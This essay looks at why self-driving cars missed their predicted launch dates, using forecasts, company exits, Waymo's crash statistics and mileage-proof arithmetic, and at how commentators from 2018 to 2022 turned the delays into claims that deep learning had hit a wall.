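Executives began to admit the problem in 2019. Jim Hackett, Ford's chief executive, said in April that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, had once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would never need a licence. He now expected them to join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years. In July Cruise postponed the service it had planned to launch that year. In November Ola Källenius, the head of Daimler, announced a "reality check", and the company began to question how much the cars would ever earn.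 Lyft pushed back its forecast for when most of its rides would be driverless from 2021 to 2029.

Some of Ford's apparent retreat was consistent with its original plan. Bryan Salesky, who ran Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, said in 2019 that the 2021 car would work only in a specific part of a city and that nobody would be able to buy one. Autocar took this as a lowering of expectations, but Ford had said in 2016 that the car would be Level 4 and for taxi services. Ford did abandon its planned volume, and then the date. In April 2020 it moved the launch to 2022 because the pandemic had stopped testing.

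Covid can't explain much of the record, since seven of the ten dates in the table had passed before the pandemic began. Brooks also rejected Covid as an excuse, arguing that such forecasts fail because forecasters underestimate how many unexpected things can go wrong, and that a pandemic is one of them.

Musk kept predicting that self-driving was close. In September 2014 he had said the technology would be ready in five or six years, which was his most cautious forecast but still proved about five years too early. By December 2015 he was saying two years. In April 2017 he said drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In November 2018 he said full self-driving was coming "next year", and in December 2020 he predicted it for 2021. Between December 2015 and December 2020, his predicted date moved back by about four years.

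Companies then began to leave the field. In December 2020 Uber gave its self-driving division and $400 million to Urmson's start-up, Aurora, in return for a stake in Aurora. Investors had valued the division at $7.25 billion in 2019. Lyft sold its own unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021, five months before the date in Zimmer's essay. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI.

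Investors were slower to react than executives. Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value by 40% in September 2019, but still valued the company at $105 billion. By October 2022, however, 14 self-driving technology companies that had recently gone public had lost 81% of their value on average, according to a Crunchbase count reported in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022). Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors in which Ford had invested in 2016, was down 95%.

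The missed deadlines probably account for only part of that 81%. Many of these companies had listed near the peak of a boom, and technology shares in general fell heavily in 2022. Oreskovic reports in the same newsletter that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, raised $101 million that week, and Jasper, which uses AI to write marketing copy, raised $125 million. This suggests that investors did not take the problems with self-driving cars as evidence against AI as a whole.

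Cruise lasted longer than most. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at night and in part of the city. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned.

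GM stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. GM's exit is poor evidence that the technology had failed, because competition was one of its reasons and Cruise's main competitor was by then carrying paying passengers in several cities.

### A sceptic's forecasts

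Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, had published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018, eleven weeks before the Tempe crash. He promised to score them every New Year's Day for 32 years. For most of them, he gave a "no earlier than" year. He meant the predictions to temper what he saw as irrational exuberance about cars, AI and space travel.

Brooks's doubts about driverless cars held up very well for the first few years. He had collected 21 industry predictions about the cars from a web page as it stood in March 2017. By January 2021, the dates for twelve of them had passed, and all twelve predictions had failed. When Musk promised a million robotaxis, Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter that they would eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020, and there were none.

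Several of his forecasts about driverless taxis have held up too. He said no major American city would have even a restricted service, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, before 2022. Cruise opened its restricted service in San Francisco in June 2022. He also said such services would not reach ten major cities before 2025, and Waymo passed ten in 2026.

Brooks's clearest mistake was being too pessimistic. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi that could pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, seven and a half years earlier. Brooks could object that Waymo's riders sometimes have to walk a short way, and that remote staff still advise a car when it gets stuck. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) had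 refused to count Waymo's first service, in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, partly because remote staff supervised every ride, it didn't run in the rain, and Chandler was not a major city. The objections about rain and Chandler were fair at the time, but neither applies to San Francisco. He described the 2032 forecast as being about matching what Uber and ordinary taxis do, and most passengers would say that Waymo does.

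He was also wrong about how driverless cars would be introduced. He expected them to start in dedicated freeway lanes, no earlier than 2021. No such lane appeared, so he was technically right about the date, but he admitted that nobody seemed to be working on one.

Brooks's scoring system favors pessimists. Only an early arrival can refute a "no earlier than" forecast, so someone who names distant years will score well for a long time whether or not they understand the technology. In both scorecards he worried that he had been too *optimistic*. Other people who corrected for the hype were also too pessimistic. Autocar suggested in 2019 that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone outside Phoenix, but San Francisco had them within five.

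### The late arrival

Waymo says it operates in 15 American metropolitan areas and completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*, October 2026). That is about ten times as many as in May 2024, when it provided about 50,000 a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*).

Data from California's regulator make the company's claim credible. Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The other states would have to supply only about 143,000 more a week for the claim to hold. The same data show that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive, so high ridership does not necessarily make the service profitable.

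Waymo's service is still small compared with the old promises. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each area, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars, about 0.4% of the million that Musk promised for 2020. Waymo itself said in 2018 that 20,000 Jaguars would soon provide up to a million trips a day. Its current half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of that.

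These are also Level 4 services, each limited to a set area. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that when Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, it let riders in gradually after tens of thousands had signed up. The San Diego service area covered about 50 square miles at first. Waymo has since expanded its service areas, in some places within weeks, but no company offers a taxi that can go anywhere.

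Tesla started much later. In April 2025 Musk said that it would begin selling rides in Austin that June, with 10 to 20 cars on the first day, and would expand to several more cities by the second half of 2026 (Mathews 2025, in *Fortune*). The rides began in June, but with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 Musk announced the first rides without one. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, offering free rides in a vehicle that has no steering wheel. In late 2026 both companies were expanding to more cities, as was Motional, another American developer.

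Waymo's nearest rival in size is Apollo Go, a Chinese service run by Baidu. Baidu reported in autumn 2025 that Apollo Go had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides in a week. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities.

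## Why reliable driving took longer than demonstrations suggested

Several companies that missed their dates already had vehicles that drove well in demonstrations. NVIDIA's test car covered ten miles of a New Jersey highway in 2016 without help. In June 2019 Starsky Robotics, a trucking start-up, sent a heavy truck 9.4 miles along Florida's Turnpike with nobody in it. Starsky's founder told Transport Topics that the truck got through a rest area, merged, changed lanes and held 55 mph.

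Ten miles without a serious mistake is very weak evidence that a vehicle can drive safely without a human driver. A system that makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles will still complete a ten-mile demonstration without one about 99 times out of 100. According to national figures that Waymo cites, an American vehicle is involved in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. With nobody on board to correct its mistakes, the system could crash up to 300 times as often.

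The same system succeeds on 99.9% of miles. Russell Ong, whom Tech Brew (2026) interviewed about rare events on the road, said that many executives would be comfortable if 99.9% were the required standard.

### How rare events defeat each stage

A self-driving system usually works in four stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A mistake at one stage causes errors in the later ones, as in Tempe, where the system kept changing its label for the pedestrian, which led to bad predictions, and the car braked too late.

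In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) retell a story about a perception failure. A program from Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford captioned a photograph of a bronze statue of a man on a horse as a man riding a horse down a street. A car that mistook a statue for a living horse and rider might wait for them to move.

Prediction can fail even when the car correctly detects every visible object. Stefik and Price give the example of a ball rolling down a sidewalk. A careful driver slows down because a child may run after it. Sensors cannot detect a child who is still behind a parked van, and a system that only projects the ball's motion will calculate that the ball is about to leave the road.

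A flooded street is a planning problem. The car may detect the water, but whether it should drive on depends on the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. By July 2026 Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline on Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

A plan that assumes a dry road can fail on ice however well the car carries it out. If ice on the road in Tempe had limited braking to 2 m/s², Uber's car would have needed about 92 metres to stop instead of 26.

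Deep learning's early successes were mostly in perception. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) writes that the inability to perceive held autonomous systems back for decades, and argues that removing this obstacle exposed harder problems of deciding, planning and acting. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) had similarly noted that robots raise problems computer-vision researchers do not typically address. A robot acts on the labels it assigns, so an error that would only lower a score in an image competition can lead it to take the wrong action.

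### The long tail

Each of these situations is rare, but there are so many that together they cause many of the remaining failures in a system that handles common situations well. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail.

If 10,000 kinds of odd event each occurred once in 10 million miles, a test fleet could drive for years without meeting most of them. Together, though, they would occur once every 1,000 miles. Fixing one kind would lower the failure rate by only 0.01 percent. Fixing them one at a time, which Stefik and Price compare to whack-a-mole, is also unreliable because a patch can have side effects elsewhere.

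The tail also limits what a network can learn from examples. Its training data may include a million ordinary cars and not one overturned boat trailer. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains that machine-learning engineers call such events "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the data the system learned from. It also criticizes companies for using "edge case", the usual term for a rare situation, to dismiss embarrassing failures as though rarity made them harmless.

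### How many miles count as proof

Even if a car could handle every rare situation, someone would still have to show that it could. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving this would take.

Let $F$ be the chance that a car fails in any one mile, and assume that every mile is equally risky. The car gets through a mile safely with probability $1-F$, and through $n$ miles in a row with probability $(1-F)^n$. If that probability is only 5% and the car still completes the distance, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below $F$. For any level of confidence $C$,

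$$C = 1-(1-F)^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

In 2013 Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so $F$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. At 95% confidence,

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{-2.996}{-1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, less than half of one percent of that distance.

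For very small failure rates, $\ln(1-F)$ is approximately $-F$, so at 95% confidence $n$ is about $3/F$. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore means driving ten times as far to prove it. The first three rows of the table come from Kalra and Paddock, and the last applies their method to a car ten times safer than a human driver.

| Failure | Benchmark rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to show the car is at least as good | Miles needed to show it is 20% better |
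|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Deaths, at a tenth of the human rate | 0.109 | 2.75 billion | about 113 billion |

The mileages in the middle column are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. A single death would raise 275 million miles to about 435 million. The right-hand column is more realistic because it allows for failures and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

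The calculation also assumes that the tester knows nothing about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it reaches the road. He and his colleagues ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. He concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that the answer depends heavily on how confident the tester was at the start. Changes to the software or to how the company uses the car complicate matters further, because miles driven before a change are only partly evidence of how safe the car is after it.

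Kalra and Paddock's result is about proving that a car is safe, and a car can be safe before anyone proves it. The same arithmetic also slows development. Engineers who want to see a failure that happens once in 100 million miles have to drive about that far, or find a way to simulate an event they may not have thought of. Progress is quick at first because failures are frequent and easy to study, but as failures become rarer, the car has to drive further to produce each one.

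### Starsky's explanation and its rivals

Starsky shut down in March 2020, nine months after its run on the Turnpike. The founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, published a long explanation, which *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) quotes at length. Seltz-Axmacher wrote that the industry's biggest problem was that "supervised machine learning doesn't live up to the hype". He called supervised learning, which trains on examples with the right answers attached, a sophisticated pattern-matching tool.

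He argued that as a model improves, new situations that it gets wrong become harder to find, and the data needed to correct it have to be more accurate. He saw exponential increases in the cost of improvement rather than in quality, so progress followed an S-curve, fast at first and then nearly flat. He thought the curve would probably level off around Level 3, where a human must still be ready to take over, and he advised against betting a business on anything higher. FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure* quotes his estimate that going from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable takes 10 to 1,000 times more work.

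The first half of this argument fits the long tail well, but the predicted ceiling at Level 3 has held up poorly. Seven months after he wrote, Waymo opened its Level 4 service in Phoenix to the public. Progress did become expensive, but for robotaxis in limited areas it did not level off below human performance.

In the same post, Starsky's founder wrote that timing, "more than anything else", had killed the company. A $20 million funding round had collapsed in November 2019, freight had been in recession for about 18 months, and the disappointing share offerings of Uber and Lyft had put investors off. Starsky had raised about $21 million, compared with nearly $300 million for its rival TuSimple. It planned to have remote drivers handle the streets at each end of the trip, which made it less dependent on AI than its competitors but less attractive to investors, who preferred businesses with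 higher margins. Its failure is therefore poor evidence about the limits of machine learning, even if its founder's analysis was partly right.

Regulation explains less of the delay than companies sometimes implied. In 2015 Musk expected regulators to add only about a year in most places. California required a trained driver in every autonomous car on its public roads when Kalra and Paddock were writing, but Waymo was still 21 months late in Arizona, where the rules were loose.

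Liability is a more plausible cause of delay. A company that removes the driver also removes the person who would usually take the blame, and an insurer can't easily price coverage when nobody has measured the failure rate. Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability. The pricing problem returns whenever a fleet moves somewhere new, which is the subject of *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

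Poor reliability caused much of the delay that people attribute to liability and some of the delay they attribute to cost. A company with convincing evidence of a very low failure rate could have bought insurance and would have found it easier to raise money.

### How driverless service became possible

Companies that succeeded started with a smaller problem. A taxi that stays inside 50 square miles encounters only some of the rare situations that can occur on the road. Its engineers can study every awkward junction in the area, and the operator can stop the service when conditions become too unusual, as Waymo did in Atlanta. A private car lacks these protections, and its owner may drive it into a flood at midnight.

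Detailed maps help in a similar way. Waymo surveys the streets in advance, so its cars carry a map of where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights should be. They can then use their perception system mainly to detect whatever differs from the map. But somebody has to make the map and keep it up to date.

Waymo also combines cameras, radar and lidar. If a camera and a lidar unit each missed one hazard in 1,000, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. The real gain is smaller because misses are often related. Heavy rain, for example, can impair several sensors at once. Uber's car had all three kinds of sensor and still hit Herzberg, even though they detected her in time.

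Remote assistance handles some of the remaining situations. A car that can't interpret a blocked street may stop and request instructions from a person in an office. The car then doesn't have to interpret every odd scene, as long as it can detect when it has failed to and stop somewhere safe. This is much easier, but remote assistance is useless in an emergency that lasts two seconds, and the staff cost money.

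Learned models have improved too, and engineers now use them for more than perception. A network trained on recorded traffic can learn that people cross in the middle of a block, a goal Uber's engineers had left off their list for pedestrians. *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay that draws on work at the start-up Perceptive Automata, describes newer self-driving firms that train their systems end to end. Sifakis, by contrast, sees AI systems in general moving towards separate modules whose behaviour engineers can understand. Since companies rarely publish what happens when they remove one component, outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from better learning and how much from maps, sensors and limits on where the cars go.

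### Waymo's crash rate against human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver, up to June 2026. The company takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require operators to file, and the human crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways from the human data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% not reported to police. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

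In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a more independent study. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the study compared about 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion human miles. The researchers read operators' accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026).

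| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Main measure | Crashes with any injury | Crashes a person would report to police |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference on main measure | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Difference in injury crashes | 82% lower | 81% lower |

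The two studies' results for injuries are very close. Waymo reports a 95% lower rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

The results vary by city. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, though inconsistent reporting to police may explain the difference (Streetsblog USA, *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar*, 2026). In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but that figure covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

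Injury figures overstate how much better driverless cars drive, because the cars are often empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal crash reports from every operator and found that about half of the cars in driverless crashes had no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars. Empty cars can't explain the lower rate of police-reportable crashes that IIHS found.

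Another suspicion, that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them from behind, is hard to sustain as a general account. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, a ratio that abrupt braking could exaggerate. But IIHS found that Waymo's cars were also 40% less likely than human-driven cars to be hit from behind.

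The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive person may compare better with Waymo than these averages suggest. Neither study covers freeways, and Waymo's cities get little or no snow. The results can't be applied to other companies, because only Waymo published enough mileage for a direct comparison.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's total at the end of June was just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and its cars would have passed that figure in July at their recent pace. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human death rate since 2014 at between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles, which implies only three or four deaths over that distance. Waymo's page groups deaths with serious injuries, and the company would need far more driving to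 demonstrate a modest improvement in deaths alone.

### What the delay measured

Missing capability and a very strict standard both contributed to the delay, and the two overlap. A car that can't handle a flooded street lacks a capability, but the gap matters so much only because even rare driving mistakes can do serious harm. One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether the same system would have been useful if its mistakes had done little harm.

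By that test, most of the delay to limited robotaxi services came from the reliability standard they had to meet. By the late 2010s the best cars could handle ordinary traffic for long stretches. A program that made one serious mistake in 1,000 attempts would have been a good product for any job where somebody could check its work before using it. There is no time to check a robotaxi's decisions before it acts on them, and going from one serious mistake in 1,000 miles to one in 300,000 means eliminating more than 99% of failures.

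People disagree about how strict the standard should be. Sifakis wants safety-critical systems to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours, and says that AI components cannot currently achieve this. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, there is about one death per 3.7 million hours of human driving, so his standard is about 27 times stricter than what human drivers achieve.

Missing capability explains much more of the delay in building a car that can drive anywhere, which is closer to what Musk promised. Waymo's service works partly because the company chose the streets, mapped them and put people on call, and nobody has shown the same safety record without those supports.

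## How commentators turned stalled cars into a verdict on deep learning

From 2018 onwards, several commentators concluded that deep learning must be close to its limits, because self-driving cars relied on it and progress on them had stalled. They didn't work out how much of the delay came from missing capability, which takes crash records and some arithmetic. Some of them forecast another AI winter.

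### Marcus's ten limits

Commentators kept quoting Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had sold a machine-learning start-up to Uber and once directed Uber's AI lab. His paper *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten weaknesses of the technique in the first days of January 2018, more than two months before the Tempe crash.

He argued that deep networks need enormous numbers of examples, while a person can learn a new concept from a one-line definition. They don't distinguish causes from correlations, nobody can easily inspect how they reach an answer, and small changes fool them. In one experiment he cited, researchers lightly defaced a stop sign and a network mistook it for a speed limit sign.

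Marcus traces many of these weaknesses to one problem, that networks do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases outside them. He demonstrated this in 1997 by training small networks to return whatever number they received. He gave them the numbers in binary and trained them only on even ones. They handled some even numbers that weren't in their training examples, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, a network returned 14 (1110), because every training example had ended in 0 and the network had learned to end every answer in 0.

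Those networks were tiny by modern standards, so Marcus also cites newer results. A team at the start-up Vicarious found that a program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when they moved the paddle to a different height. Two other researchers added a misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%.

This argument barely involves cars, which come up only in a later section on hype, alongside chatbots and a Facebook assistant that the company had largely abandoned. If driverless cars disappointed too, Marcus wrote, "the whole field of AI could be in for a sharp downturn", in popularity as well as funding. This forecast of how people would react to the cars is close to the second step that the hypothesis depends on. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) had reported his warning of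 an AI winter by 3 January.

Marcus wanted researchers to keep deep learning but combine it with older "symbolic" programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols, as algebra does. He also remarked in passing that apocalyptic fears about AI still seemed like science fiction. He dismissed the warnings before most of the robotaxi deadlines had passed, and so before most of the disappointment.

### A viral forecast

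The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski made self-driving cars his main evidence in *AI winter is well on its way*, which he published on his blog on 28 May 2018, ten weeks after the Tempe crash. He pointed out that NVIDIA's test car in California could not drive ten miles without a disengagement (when the human takes over). Tesla had missed its date for a coast-to-coast drive, and Autopilot still couldn't recognise a traffic light.

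Piekniewski called the Uber crash "by far the biggest pin punching through the AI bubble". He had read the NTSB's preliminary report and made the good point that the system spent seconds deciding what the object was when it only needed to avoid hitting it. But the details in the final report, 18 months later, point mostly to Uber's design choices, so his strongest example largely reflected one company's engineering.

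Piekniewski also argued that deep learning does not scale. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had about 60 million weights, and he asked whether networks 1,000 times larger were even 100 times as capable. In image recognition, results had levelled off once networks used roughly ten times AlexNet's computing power. The projects that used far more were mostly game-playing programs, which can generate endless training data in a simulator. He concluded that extra computing power helps little without far more data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that data.

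This was his most testable claim, and it failed within about two years. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet. It could continue almost any passage in fluent prose, far better than much smaller models could. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word in existing text, without anyone having to label it. Piekniewski had overlooked that source of data, although his own proposed remedy for self-driving was related. He wanted systems to learn by predicting everything their sensors would pick up, not just the right steering command.

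Some of his evidence was slight. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a well-known promoter of deep learning, and took the drop from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018 as a sign of fading confidence. His forecast was also hard to test. He compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point, but no one can predict when.

Piekniewski's follow-up that autumn, *AI winter* (2018), reported that the post had received nearly a quarter of a million views and coverage by Bloomberg, Forbes, Politico and the BBC. VentureBeat reprinted an edited version as *The AI winter is well on its way*. Tickets for the field's main conference had meanwhile sold out in minutes. Piekniewski reconciled this with his forecast by calling hype a lagging indicator, which would make a boom as compatible with a coming winter as a slump.

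Readers had complained that he left out Waymo, the leader in the field. He replied that Waymo's cars reportedly had trouble merging and turning left, and that the company was nowhere near a serious deployment. Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public two years later. He also mentioned that no AI had solved *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game that learning programs had long failed to master. He later added a note, dated 1 November, saying that OpenAI had solved it.

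### The press joins the crash to a winter

In July 2018 The Verge ran an article on self-driving cars and an "AI roadblock". *Apple wraps itself in AI just in time for another 'AI winter'* (Peters, 2018) reprinted its opening, in which AI experts worried that reliable self-driving could be "years, if not decades" away and Marcus was bracing for an AI winter. Peters's headline was about Apple, whose AI products mostly had nothing to do with driving, but he used The Verge's article to express scepticism about AI generally.

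The Verge's argument rested on generalisation, the problem Marcus had demonstrated with even and odd numbers. Mind Matters (2018) quoted its examples at length, including a Tesla that drove into the side of a white trailer in 2016, confused by the trailer's height and the bright sun, and the Uber car in Tempe. Each crash involved something unusual. Rodney Brooks, the sceptical forecaster, largely agreed with the article, but his post about it, *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, took issue with Ng, who was also in the self-driving business.

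Ng proposed persuading pedestrians to behave less erratically, for instance by using crosswalks, where software is more likely to identify them. Critics took the suggestion as an admission that the technology could not deliver the cars companies had first described. "The AI we would really need hasn't yet arrived," Marcus said in a story that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution carried that August.

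Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, also from August 2018, made the connection most directly. Its main reasons to fear a winter were the unrealistic launch dates from Tesla, GM and Ford and the death in Tempe. It also cited Piekniewski's view that deep learning had slowed, and noted that a network trained on house cats cannot recognise a lion.

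The most substantial evidence in the piece came from Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon University's dean of computer science. He said that to launch in the early 2020s, developers would have to cut safety drivers' interventions by more than 60% every year. The actual reduction was about 20% in some years and below 10% in others. Small differences in the annual rate matter a great deal here. If interventions fall by a fraction $r$ each year, the time they take to fall to a thousandth of their starting level is

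$$t = \frac{\ln(1000)}{-\ln(1-r)}$$

which is about 7.5 years at 60%, 31 years at 20% and 135 years at 5%. Moore's pessimism was reasonable for a car that has to drive everywhere, though not for a limited service like Waymo's.

Other reporters saw the same flaws but drew a milder conclusion. Axios' *A car that's better without a driver* (September 2018) called deep learning "brittle" but judged that the industry had "real autonomy within sight". It mentioned engineers combining learned pattern-matching with explicit rules, roughly what Marcus had recommended for AI as a whole.

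### From cars to computing costs

In 2019, several prominent arguments that deep learning was nearing its limits did not rely on self-driving cars. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, used 25 years of research papers to suggest that the era of deep learning might end. People in the industry worried about the price of computing.

Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, raised this at a conference in July. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019), he cited an OpenAI analysis showing that the computing power used by the most advanced systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. "This is keeping me up at night," he said, because companies such as Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of what they could afford to spend on one experiment. If computing prices held steady, tenfold growth would turn a $1 million experiment into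 a $1 billion one in three years. The article mentions cars only to compare carbon emissions, reporting that training a large language model could produce more carbon than five cars do in their lifetimes.

Pesenti expected more computing power to keep bringing gains, only more slowly. He was surely right that nobody could sustain tenfold growth for long, but growth did not peak in 2019. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced the next year, was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Pesenti later left the company, and Weights & Biases interviewed him about why progress in language models excited him. He remained sceptical of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine as capable as a person in all areas. Yet Yann LeCun had founded Pesenti's lab with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence, Fortune (2020) reported.

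That November, BigDATAwire published *Deep Learning Has Hit a Wall, Intel's Rao Says* (2019). Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products group, meant that neural networks were growing faster than the hardware they ran on. He said the solution was to rethink how processors, memory and networks work together, and Intel had an obvious interest in selling that solution. Rao was describing an engineering and cost problem, which is different from claiming that neural networks can't reason.

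### An "AI autumn"

At the start of 2020 the BBC article *Researchers* reported what people in the field thought about whether an AI winter was coming. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, preferred the term "AI autumn", and Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described a general feeling that the field had plateaued. But Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind thought the research was still at an early stage, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge said the field was still in its "wonder years".

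The BBC's reporter also wrote that as the 2010s went on, people took talk of AGI and of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "less and less seriously". This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, but the reporter cites no poll or other measurement, and attributes the change to computers still excelling only at narrow tasks. The article lists driving cars among the complex tasks that machines had mastered. Although it is sympathetic to Marcus's critique, the academic paper *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) also counts semi-autonomous vehicles among deep learning's successes.

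The Economist devoted its Technology Quarterly of June 2020 to the stalling enthusiasm for AI. The lead article, Cross's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, discussed self-driving cars prominently, as one case among several. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had declared in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and four years later the world was short of them. During the pandemic, doctors and officials were mostly relying on old methods. Managers were finding AI hard to introduce, and a venture-capital fund's survey of European AI start-ups found that 40% did not seem to use any AI.

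Cross then argued that machine learning recognises patterns but struggles with reasoning and common sense, and that this sets fundamental limits unless there is another breakthrough. In one paragraph, he concluded that self-driving cars "may never arrive at all", that chatbots would have limited uses, and that worries about AI threatening humanity's survival "seem overblown".

This is the clearest case of a commentator moving from disappointing technology to disbelief in the warnings. But the cars only illustrated his premise about reasoning and common sense, and he could have reached the same conclusion from radiology and chatbots alone. The cars also turned out to be a poor example, since Waymo's public launch came only four months later.

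But he wrote that "another full-blown winter is unlikely" because billions of people already used AI every day.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus did not use his slogan as a title until 10 March 2022, when Nautilus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, though it is often used to describe the mood of 2018. In the first section of his 2018 paper, he had already asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall, and said that he had anticipated one in 2012.

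By 2022 Marcus's main target was language models. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that such models improved predictably as they grew, a pattern known as scaling laws. Marcus objected that these are observed trends that may stop, and that getting better at predicting words isn't the same as understanding them. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone who had added a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, the model continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. He cited work at DeepMind and Google as evidence that scaling was already faltering, because larger models there had become more fluent but not much more truthful or much better at reasoning.

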